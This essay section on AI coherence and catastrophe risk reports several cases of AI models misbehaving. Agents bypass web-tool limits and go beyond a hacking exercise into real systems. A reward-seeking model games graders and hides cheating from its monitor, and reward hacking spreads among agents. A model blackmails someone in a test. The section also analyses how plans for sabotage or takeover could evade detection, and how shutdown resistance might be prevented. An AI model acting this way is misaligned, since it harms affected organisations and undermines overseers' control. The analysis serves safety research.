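Anthropic found similar behaviour on real websites during its own tests and internal work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups Claude's actions into four categories: exploiting a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

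The last two categories involve an obstacle, as in the meltdown study. But an agent can submit a form without meeting any obstacle, by taking a task one step further than anyone wanted.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified the agencies. It left out many details to protect the organisations, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement. Moon (2026) reported the news under a blunter headline, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). This removes the immediate danger but makes the tests less like ordinary use.

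In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without some of Anthropic's usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

If this behaviour was equally likely in every run, the formula above gives it an error-incoherence of 0.79, compared with at most 0.35 for the meltdowns. But in both cases, a model may just have been continuing its assigned task. The scores differ because Mythos 5's behaviour was less frequent than the meltdowns, and they don't measure why it happened.

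In September, Anthropic had assessed four other incidents, in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured. Anthropic called the models' conduct misaligned, but found no sign that any of them had a goal beyond the assigned task. It identified two recurring problems, recklessness and "biased reasoning".

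The biased reasoning is a failure of belief coherence. Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation, despite a good deal of evidence that it wasn't. When the researchers showed separate copies the same evidence without the rest of the run, the copies were much more likely to judge that the system was real. The model's reading of the evidence therefore seems to have depended on what it was doing at the time.

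Here, conflicting beliefs made it easier for the model to continue, rather than making its plans fail as the reassuring reading predicts, because its errors consistently favoured carrying on. Such errors can also mislead the people watching. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated.

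### A false report about a Chinese ship

AI can contribute to a serious accident without taking any action itself. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military used AI for an intelligence report that falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report circulated in the military, which prepared to intercept the ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

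*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises the account of CNN's four anonymous sources. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave intelligence about the ship's manifest to a chatbot, which combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up this result in the usual format of an intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and stopped the operation. One source said the false report "almost started a war".

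News accounts differ slightly about who made the mistake. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst in its summary and to the chatbot in its main text. As far as anyone has reported, the chatbot made one factual error. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and nobody has said whether the chatbot would have given the same answer again. The error may have come from conflicting beliefs or from a false belief the chatbot held consistently.

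People made the rest of the mistakes:

- The analyst apparently accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it well enough against the manifest.
- By having AI write up the findings, the analyst gave a guess the look of an ordinary intelligence product.
- Officers began preparing an armed operation before anyone had examined the evidence behind the report.
- The military had no single standard for verifying information that came from AI.

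The first of these mistakes is common. Defense One (2026) describes research from Wharton, a business school, in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the model's answers even when they knew those answers were wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Over many years, habits like this could contribute to a slow loss of human control, but in the case above, one wrong answer nearly caused a battle.

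Carlsmith's point about the limited power of systems that don't seek more is little comfort here, because the people who believed the chatbot had ships and aircraft at their disposal, even though the chatbot itself had none. The accident didn't depend on the chatbot having goals, so making its goals more or less coherent would have changed nothing.

### Three checkers with one blind spot

One remedy is to have several people or systems check each answer and to follow the majority. Suppose each of three checkers is wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one checker's error makes another's no more likely. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

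*3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298*

If three checkers are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time, or once in 3,400 decisions. But if all three are always wrong about the same cases, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, the same as a single checker.

Most real cases fall in between. Suppose some of each checker's errors come from a shared cause that misleads all three, and the rest are independent. The table applies this assumption to the hospital, where three checkers vote on each of the 500 daily orders.

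| Share of each checker's errors that come from a common cause | How often the majority is wrong | Wrong decisions per week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 1 |
| One tenth | 0.12% | 4 |
| Half | 0.51% | 18 |
| All | 1% | 35 |

Even if checkers share only a small fraction of their errors, those errors cause most of the failures that remain. Five independent checkers would reduce the failure rate to about 0.001%. But if a tenth of each checker's errors have a common cause, no number of extra checkers can bring the rate below 0.1%.

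Checkers can share errors because they are copies of one model, because different models have learned the same mistakes, or because they rely on the same evidence. If three officers had each read the analyst's report about the ship, the same sentence could have misled all of them. The officials who stopped the operation went back to the intelligence behind the report, so they had a chance to catch an error that its other readers had missed.

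### Cheating that spreads

Agents' errors can also start out independent and become correlated as the agents watch one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty. The only way to pass was to cheat, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or report the fault.

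Most of the experiments used agents running an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could see what their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

If three agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, most of the team would cheat in about 1.4% of cases. Suppose instead that the first agent works alone and the other two see its accepted work. Whenever the first agent cheats, at least one of the others will almost certainly follow, so most of the team will cheat in at least about 7% of cases, roughly five times as often as if they cheated independently.

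Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. When agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. One likely reason is that even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test.

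Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Every network had one planted cheater, and the system labelled nothing as accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating didn't persist.

The results suggest that agents don't act independently when they can see one another's work, but they don't show that every AI check will fail. The reviewer caught nearly every cheat, and the number of cheats didn't seem to affect its judgment. Warnings also reduced cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after two warnings. A fresh agent that received only its predecessor's notes cheated at close to the ordinary rate.

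Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Claude models generally, since Vaid mentions another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat.

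The spread of cheating among agents weakens the reassuring argument that copies of an incoherent system would share no wrong aim. Agents whose aims are weak enough to change with the agents around them may copy one another until they all go wrong in the same way. In Vaid's experiments, the individual agents had poor goal coherence, since the same model with the same instructions nearly always followed the rule in one setting and nearly always broke it in another. Yet teams of these agents could be very consistent in doing the wrong thing.

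### Is this what "rogue AI" means?

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Archer and Nobel Suhendra (2026) argue that incidents like these are not evidence of rogue AI. Their main examples are the Anthropic model that blackmailed an employee in a test and the OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Archer and Suhendra begin by arguing that people who fear rogue AI contradict themselves when they imagine a machine with general intelligence that carries out an instruction literally, however ruinous the result. A chess engine can be that single-minded because it operates in a closed world where the goal never changes. To act well in the open world, they say, an intelligence must be able to notice when events have made its plan absurd, and then question the plan. They conclude that a fully general intelligence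 would not carry out an absurd command.

Archer and Suhendra call language models "plot extenders", which continue whatever story their instructions and earlier text have begun. On this view, a model can't experience the story as having become absurd, so behavior that looks like rebellion is really the limit of the model's generality. They don't conclude that such systems are safe, and they think talk of rogue AI hides the real risk.

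This describes many of the accidents well. An agent that makes a great effort over a file that never existed has failed to consider whether the file was worth the trouble. Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar problem in one of the hacking incidents. It recognised that its target was a real company, assumed it was part of the exercise, and almost never questioned that assumption.

But the argument for takeover also applies to an AI that understands its instructions. A tax lawyer who uses a loophole usually knows what the legislators meant. An AI might likewise understand exactly what its makers wanted, think carefully about its own plans, and still prefer something else, because the ability to question a goal doesn't determine which goal it will have afterwards.

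The incidents also suggest that models can sometimes reconsider what they're doing. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Another model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its surroundings were real. It continued in most of the re-runs, so stopping may have been luck, but a model that couldn't question its assumptions about the situation should have continued every time.

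This looks more like an unreliable skill than a fixed boundary. In a simulated version of its incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But greater general ability alone may not help, since the more capable models in the meltdown study did some unsafe things more often.

Other cases look less like stubborn obedience. Anthropic has published case studies in which models acted on motives of their own against a user's instructions, for example to protect another model. Archer and Suhendra could answer that these models were continuing a familiar kind of AI story. Kutasov and colleagues' suspicion about the science fiction in models' training data partly supports this answer.

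Even if that is right, it offers little protection. A system that continues the story of an AI resisting its makers will do what such an AI would do, for as long as it can keep the story going. Like the amoebas in Gwern's parody, its victims would be no better off for learning that it had no aims of its own. Today's models can sometimes stay coherent for a long time. The hacking runs Anthropic assessed in September each lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

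## How much coherence a misaligned AI would need to cause a catastrophe

Since 2025, Anthropic has published reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own will do something misaligned that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Much of their argument depends on a judgement about how coherent the model is. Anthropic has to decide whether it has built a model that misbehaves in one run out of thousands or one that pursues the same wrong goal in every run, because the two require different precautions.

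### What Anthropic claims about its models' goals

In its pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the model "is unlikely to have dangerous goals or values that are stable across interactions" but "may still take clearly-misaligned actions in rare isolated contexts". Anthropic thinks that in those cases the model's aim comes largely from the immediate situation and isn't one it had all along.

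Most of the evidence came from a pre-release audit that used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of human conversation with the model. Early versions were "frequently incoherent" and often played characters with various goals, many of them undesirable. The finished model did this only when it was more or less prompted to. In extreme scenarios it still sometimes tried to blackmail people or steal a copy of itself, but it nearly always openly described what it was doing. The same methods had also caught subtle faults that researchers planted in models as an exercise.

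Anthropic also noticed that the worst behaviour was usually cartoonish and not very competent. In a few extreme cases, the model added stage directions to its responses. This fits the reassuring view that incoherence makes misalignment less dangerous, since the model seemed to lose some of its skill when it stepped out of its usual character. But that may only be because it had little training in playing other characters.

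Anthropic states substantial limits to its assessment of Opus 4. It did not think it had found every worrying behaviour, and its methods were far from ruling out a rare harmful act that fits inside a single conversation. It also expected models in the near future to be able to subvert many of its tests deliberately. Part of its case rested on Opus 4 being unreliable. The model often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, so a long plot would probably have failed where somebody could see it.

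Anthropic then considered nine pathways to catastrophe and rated each by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest act would be. To ruin safety research by doing deliberately poor work, the model would need to misbehave very often, though each act would be easy. Anthropic counted the lack of stable bad goals as strong protection against this. Leaking company secrets would take only a few easy acts. Anthropic felt least able to rule out this pathway, although it was also the furthest from direct catastrophic harm.

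### From "coherent" to "pervasive"

In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed, Anthropic called any model trained by its current methods "relatively unlikely to have dangerous coherent misaligned goals". In April 2026, Anthropic likewise wrote that it did not believe Claude Mythos Preview had "dangerous coherent goals" of the relevant kind, but that it had seen the model willing to do misaligned things to complete tasks.

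The newest report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. None of its eight main claims contains the word "coherent". The nearest equivalent is "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", and Anthropic separately claims that the expected harm from "context-dependent" misalignment is low. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, pervasive misalignment appears over a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss.

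The first claim in Anthropic's argument has also changed. In 2025, it was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks. In August 2026, it was that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably can't do much without giving themselves away. This change was probably unavoidable, because once models can work for 10 hours or more at a stretch, a company can't count on a long plot failing on its own. Anthropic acknowledges that these covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

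thezvi agrees that pervasive misalignment would probably have come to light, but doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous. The context might be that the model is confident nobody is testing it, or that it finally has enough leverage to gain a lot. A model like that could have a perfectly coherent goal and still behave well in nearly every run.

An Anthropic experiment described by thezvi makes this less hypothetical. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward. When a task involved a grader or a score, the model often did whatever would raise the score, including things it had not practised in training. When the researchers told it they would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done or override its monitor. When there was no grader, it still looked well behaved. The model wasn't fully consistent and sometimes declined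 to cheat for no obvious reason, but its misbehaviour served a purpose that most ordinary conversations would never reveal.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall risk estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. These terms have no strict definition, as thezvi points out, so it is hard to say how large the change is. Outside review has been limited. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not the evidence behind it.

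The August list of eight pathways omits leaks, which needed the least coherence. Anthropic also excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code from this threat. That is a reasonable way to define misalignment, but thezvi relays Nate Soares's argument that an AI that isn't misaligned itself could still produce misaligned AIs by setting them up carelessly.

### Four routes to a catastrophe

Most of the pathways to catastrophe that Anthropic describes involve AI acting inside the company. More generally, AI could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways that require very different amounts of coherence: a single destructive act, sustained sabotage, a strategic takeover, or a slow loss of human control that no AI planned.

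| Route | Beliefs | Goals | Consistency between runs | Coherence over a long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One destructive act | Accurate about the tools at hand | A harmful aim for a short time, or none | None | Little |
| Sustained sabotage | Accurate about which work matters | A push in the same direction on many tasks | High | Little in any one run |
| Strategic takeover | Consistent across several fields | Stable, and strong enough to act on | High, if copies must cooperate | High |
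| Slow loss of control | Good enough for each job | Only the assigned ones | Enough for people to rely on it | Enough for each job |

Incoherence is least reassuring when a catastrophe takes only **one destructive act**. If one run in a million goes badly wrong and the rest are faultless, a company that runs the model a million times has a 63% chance of at least one bad run, and after five million runs the chance is over 99%. This route is limited by how much harm one run can do. The false report about the Chinese ship came close to causing a catastrophe because the people who believed it commanded armed forces. Designing and releasing a new disease, by contrast, would be a long project even if the final step took a second.

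An AI that carries out sabotage over a long period has to avoid detection many times. Suppose a model spoils safety experiments, and each act has a 1% chance of being recognised as deliberate. After 100 acts, there is a 37% chance that none has been recognised. The model could act less often, but it would then need to choose its moments well, and separate copies would have to settle on the same low rate without communicating. In one of Anthropic's 2025 tests, a model had to sabotage rarely enough to escape spot checks and often enough to succeed at least once. Opus 4 did extremely badly when the checks were intermittent, but was somewhat competent when it could easily tell monitored work from unmonitored work.

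A similar result can happen without a saboteur. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from Redwood Research, an organisation that works on keeping control of AI systems that may be misaligned, attributes much of the misbehaviour of current models to a drive to *appear* successful, produced by a "kludge of motivations" and not by a single coherent goal. A thousand AI research assistants that each make weak results look a little stronger would push a safety programme in the same direction as a saboteur would, without wanting it to fail. This requires only that their errors lean the same way, whatever their motives.

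People could slowly lose control even if no AI had a misaligned goal. In their 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI replaces that work, people lose their leverage, even if every system does what its owner asks. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from automated forces has less reason to listen to its citizens.

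On this route, coherence makes matters worse. Governments wouldn't hand a ministry to a system that often contradicts itself, so persistently incoherent AI would leave people in their jobs. But incoherence could add to what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls accumulative existential risk, in which many lesser harms, such as manipulation, security failures and economic disruption, weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived. Accidents caused by erratic AI could be among those harms. In either case, competition and dependence keep pushing society toward harm, so no AI has to aim for it.

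### The arithmetic of a long plan

A takeover differs from the other routes in that a great many things have to go right in order. If a plan has *n* steps and each succeeds with probability *p*, the whole plan succeeds with probability

*pⁿ*

If each step of a 100-step plan has a 99% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The plan is more likely than not to have failed by step 69.

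That calculation assumes that any lapse makes the plan fail, but people often lapse and still continue with their plans. If the AI catches and repairs nine in ten of its lapses, the chance of one that ruins the plan falls from 1% to 0.1% per step, and the plan succeeds about 90% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other plan lengths and repair rates.

| Steps in the plan | No lapses repaired | 9 in 10 repaired | 99 in 100 repaired |
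|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

A plan ten times as long has the same chance of success if unrepaired lapses are about a tenth as frequent per step. So a system that makes many mistakes can carry out long plans if it is good at noticing and fixing them. Sohl-Dickstein's formula for effective capability, which multiplies ability by the share of it applied coherently, doesn't account for this error correction.

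An AI's ability to repair its mistakes depends heavily on the coherence of its beliefs. An agent that mistypes a command gets an error message, but one that falsely believes its business has closed may read every later event as confirmation. Suppose an AI lapses on 1% of steps, and a fifth of those lapses come from false beliefs that it never questions. Even if it repairs every other lapse, its chance of completing 100 steps is 82%, and its chance of completing 1,000 is 14%. Making fewer typing errors wouldn't raise those figures, because the AI already repairs those errors.

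All these numbers depend on lapses at different steps being independent, but real lapses probably cluster. In the extreme case, 1% of runs go wrong at every step and the other 99% never go wrong. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and so does the whole plan, whether it has 10 steps or 1,000. Multiplying an average success rate over many steps can therefore badly underestimate how often an AI would succeed if its failures are concentrated in a few runs. It can also overestimate the success of an AI that faces opposition, because people who notice something odd at step 40 will make step 41 harder.

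Further attempts raise the chance of success even more. If each attempt has a 37% chance of working, two independent attempts have about a 60% chance of at least one success, five have a 90% chance and ten have a 99% chance. Even the 1,000-step plan with no repairs, which works about once in 23,000 tries, would have a 35% chance of working at least once if 10,000 copies of the AI tried it independently.

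But that assumes a failed attempt costs nothing. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that a failed one alerts people, who then put a stop to all further attempts. An AI that keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped will succeed with probability

*s / (s + (1 − s)d)*

If an AI gets each step right 99% of the time and many copies attempt a 100-step plan, the chance that one succeeds before any failure raises the alarm is about 54%, assuming half of failures raise it. For a 1,000-step plan, the chance is at most about 0.4%, however many copies try, even if only one failure in a hundred raises the alarm. Running more copies therefore adds much more to the chance of success when the plan is fairly good than when it is very unlikely to work.

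Copies may also fail together. If all of them wrongly believe that nobody reads the logs at night, 10,000 attempts are little better than one. A takeover also requires the copies to share a goal, so the most dangerous copies would be ones that share a goal but make different mistakes. Measurements of error-incoherence can't distinguish this case from a model with no goal.

### How high is the bar?

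Grace argued in 2022 that nobody knows how strongly training and markets push AI systems towards having goals, or how goal-directed a system must be before it becomes dangerous. Both questions are still open, and the answer to the second depends on the route to catastrophe. Her machine made of reflexes couldn't execute a 1,000-step plan against people who adapt. But it could easily replace an office full of clerks or carry out one terrible reflex, and it could do the work of a saboteur if enough of its reflexes pushed towards the same outcome. Her argument is therefore a good reason to doubt confident predictions of takeover, but little reason to think the other routes are safe.

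Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a middle position in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He rejects the assumption that an AI must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, because models seem to him psychologically complicated, with many humanlike motives and characters learned from text. He still thinks they could be dangerous. A model might imitate stories about AI rebellions, reason its way to an extreme moral conclusion, or decide that it is playing a game it must win by defeating everyone else.

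This account fits a single destructive act very well, because a strange conviction needs to last only as long as the act. It fits sustained sabotage and takeover less easily. If the conviction appears in one run in five, most runs in a plan that depends on many of them will lack it. But Amodei expects some of the bad behaviour to be coherent and persistent, and he expects long-run coherence to grow as models take on longer tasks. For his account to cover sabotage and takeover, the conviction would have to last through one very long run or come up reliably in the same circumstances, as the cheating did in the reward-seeking version of Opus 4.8. Slow loss of control doesn't depend on such convictions.

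In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs will become coherent as they become competent. They think training an AI to succeed at hard tasks rewards it for overcoming obstacles, and that a system that does this across enough tasks will behave as if it wants things. They expect its preferences to be strange, tangled by-products of training rather than one simple goal, and they think people would die because a superintelligence had other uses for the world's resources. Evidence that models have messy values therefore doesn't count against their view.

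Evidence that models don't *act* on their values would be a better objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. They argue that AI would take over, which is the route to catastrophe that demands the most coherence, and their argument requires AI to apply the persistence it learns on assigned work to its own preferences. So far, there is much stronger evidence that AI learns this persistence than that it uses it for its own preferences. Agents in the meltdown study pursued a missing file with great determination, but models in the essay competition wrote no better for the outcomes they ranked highest. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that those systems are weak and that a superintelligence would have more to gain. That may be right, but then studies of current models are weak evidence for or against their conclusion. Their book's case for takeover also adds little about other kinds of catastrophe,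 which much less capable systems could cause.

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* is the most useful account for comparing the routes, because it separates three things that tend to increase together. More capable AIs are more likely to deceive and work against their developers undetected, especially if they can do more reasoning that nobody can read. Companies will use these AIs more, give them more access, and check them less. The AIs will also be better at gaining power or causing trouble when they try.

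Increased access raises the risk on all four routes, even if the systems stay as incoherent as they are now. A hospital that lets its purchasing agent place orders without approval makes a single bad order more dangerous, whatever the agent's goals. Greater skill and a greater chance of deception matter most for sabotage and takeover. Slow loss of control requires only systems good enough for people to depend on, and can happen without deception or a struggle for power.

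Redwood Research also gives some very uncertain estimates, which assume that developers make no special effort against hidden misalignment. AIs that triple the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for AIs that speed up the research tenfold, and to 25% for AIs just able to automate it fully. The risk therefore grows a hundredfold over a range of abilities that some developers hope to cover in a few years. Incoherence would cancel out this increase only if a misaligned system's chance of sustaining a plot fell a hundredfold over the same range, while companies were training the same systems to complete longer and longer projects.

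### Goals that spread after release

The estimates so far assume that a model's goals are fixed by the time it is released. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this overlooks the most likely near-term way for AIs to become consistently hostile. An initially aligned model may adopt a bad goal in some unusual context, and the goal may then spread to other copies. Redwood thinks the Mythos risk report addresses this reasonably well but other companies' reports don't.

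Whether such a goal dies out depends on how many other runs each affected run influences. If the average is 0.5, a single bad run leads on average to two affected runs, including itself. At 0.9, it leads to ten. Above 1, the goal can keep spreading until something stops it. If agents share notes, review one another's work and learn from the same records, the average could cross 1 without any change to the model.

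Vaid's experiments give mixed evidence about where the threshold is, since cheating spread quickly through teams but a couple of honest warnings almost stopped it. Copying a trick that solves an immediate problem is also much easier than adopting a long-term aim. But if long-term aims did spread this way, auditors could correctly find no stable dangerous goal in a single model before release, and the company could still end up with thousands of copies that shared one.

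## Leaving an AI's preferences incomplete so that it accepts shutdown

If a model can pick up a bad goal after its release, its owners need to be able to switch it off. According to the argument for takeover, it will resist, because an AI can achieve very little once it is off. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes to avoid this by training an AI to care how well it does its work but to have no preference about how long it keeps working.

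That would deliberately leave a gap in the AI's preferences. According to a well-known argument, capable agents will close such gaps because the gaps cost them money.

### How to lose a dollar

A money pump is a series of trades that costs someone money and leaves them no better off, like the swaps made by the shopper with circular tastes in fruit. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the idea to argue that capable AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility, which means scoring every outcome and picking the action with the highest average score. Otherwise, he argued, it could lose things it valued and get nothing in return. Yudkowsky similarly argues that strong enough optimisation will remove any incoherence that people could easily predict, so people shouldn't expect to know in advance where a very capable agent will contradict itself.

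An agent can maximise expected utility only if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley describes someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. If she still can't rank them, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

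She prefers the egg with the dollar (A) to the egg alone (A-minus), but doesn't rank the album (B) against either. If she starts with A, she may swap it for B and then swap B for A-minus, because she doesn't prefer A to B or B to A-minus. She would then have lost a dollar, even if she had known about both trades from the start.

She can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up A, this rule forbids A-minus, so she keeps the album. She still doesn't have to decide whether the album is better than the egg.

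Thornley also shows that the rule never makes her act against her preferences if she knows which trades are coming, can think ahead, and has transitive preferences (if she prefers one thing to a second and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third). If the rule did force her to take something worse than the option it ruled out, everything left would be worse than A, because the ruled-out option was itself worse than A. But she would have seen this coming and kept A.

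### What the theorems prove

Thornley's title refers to a claim common in writing on AI safety, that mathematicians have proved that any agent which doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to such losses. He checked the theorems people cite and found that none of them proves this. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions, including completeness, but their theorem isn't about losses. "Dutch book" arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that do worse than an alternative, but it assumes complete preferences. Omohundro overlooked completeness in his own derivation.

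In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four conditions. The arguments for the three conditions other than completeness assume that the agent's preferences are already complete, so they don't apply to an agent whose preferences remain incomplete. Adam Bales, another philosopher, also concluded that the argument from exploitation fails, though he thinks we can learn something from its failure about how to model advanced AI.

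A critic discussing *There are no coherence theorems* called the title wrong and said that Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. The disagreement over the title is partly about what counts as a coherence theorem. The more important dispute is over the rule, because some philosophers consider it irrational for a choice between two options to depend on what one turned down earlier. Thornley replies that an engineer needs to know only whether an AI can follow the rule, and that it plainly can. This seems right, though an agent that loses its records, as some of the vending agents did, could still be money-pumped.

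Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had raised a different objection in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). He argued that proving an AI maximises some utility function would reveal little about what it does, because every possible behaviour maximises one. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, the function only has to rate what the agent actually did above everything else it could have done. For example, a doorstop maximises a function that rates lying still highest.

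*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that he overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is still pressure toward such behaviour. Shah and Grace could both be right if coherence does not entail goal-directed behaviour but training that removes wasteful behaviour tends to produce it. The takeover argument and the worry that the gaps in an AI's preferences will close both require only that tendency.

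### No preference about when to stop

Thornley first presented his proposal in *The shutdown problem*, and now calls it POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until someone shuts the agent down. A POST-agent may strongly prefer one 10-hour life to another, but has no preference between any 10-hour life and any 20-hour life, however good or bad either is. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent always chooses an option it prefers and chooses at random when it has no preference.

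Exact indifference between a shorter and a longer life wouldn't be enough, because any small improvement to the longer life would make the agent prefer it and give the agent a reason to resist shutdown. If the agent's preferences have a gap between the two lives instead, a small improvement to the longer one doesn't make the agent prefer it.

Outside the laboratory, a POST-agent never chooses between fixed lengths of time before shutdown. Whether or not it resists, it might be shut down early and it might not. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between lengths won't give anything up to change those chances, just as someone who likes all the flavours on an ice-cream wheel equally won't bribe the seller to bias the spin. If so, the agent won't choose at random whether to resist when people try to switch it off.

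In his example, an agent wants only paperclips and can either allow or resist shutdown. Resisting costs one paperclip.

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and resists shutdown, while a POST-agent compares the rows one column at a time. The POST-agent does better by allowing shutdown whether the end comes early or late, so it doesn't resist. Thornley calls this property neutrality. It doesn't depend on the agent having good goals, so he offers it as a third line of defence in case developers fail both to align an AI and to make it averse to resisting.

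A neutral agent can still plan ahead. If it meets a few more conditions, it will give up $1 now for $3 later. It behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die, although it may know that it can affect when it is shut down.

Such a person might be reckless, and so might the agent. Suppose it can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing makes early shutdown 99% likely, while honest work makes it 1% likely. Honest work is worth $100 on average and theft about $3, but the neutral agent steals, because theft pays a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can then shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That works for theft, but not for a single destructive act that people can't undo, and the threat of shutdown would not deter a neutral agent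 from committing one.

### Rewarding variety

To train a POST-agent, developers put it in the same situation many times and pay it less for repeating a length. The scheme is called DReST, and the reward in round *i* is

*reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (score ÷ best possible score at that length)*

Here *n* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *λ* is a constant between 0 and 1. Suppose *λ* is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long one in each of the first four rounds. In the fifth, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9², or 0.81, while switching multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or 1.23. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

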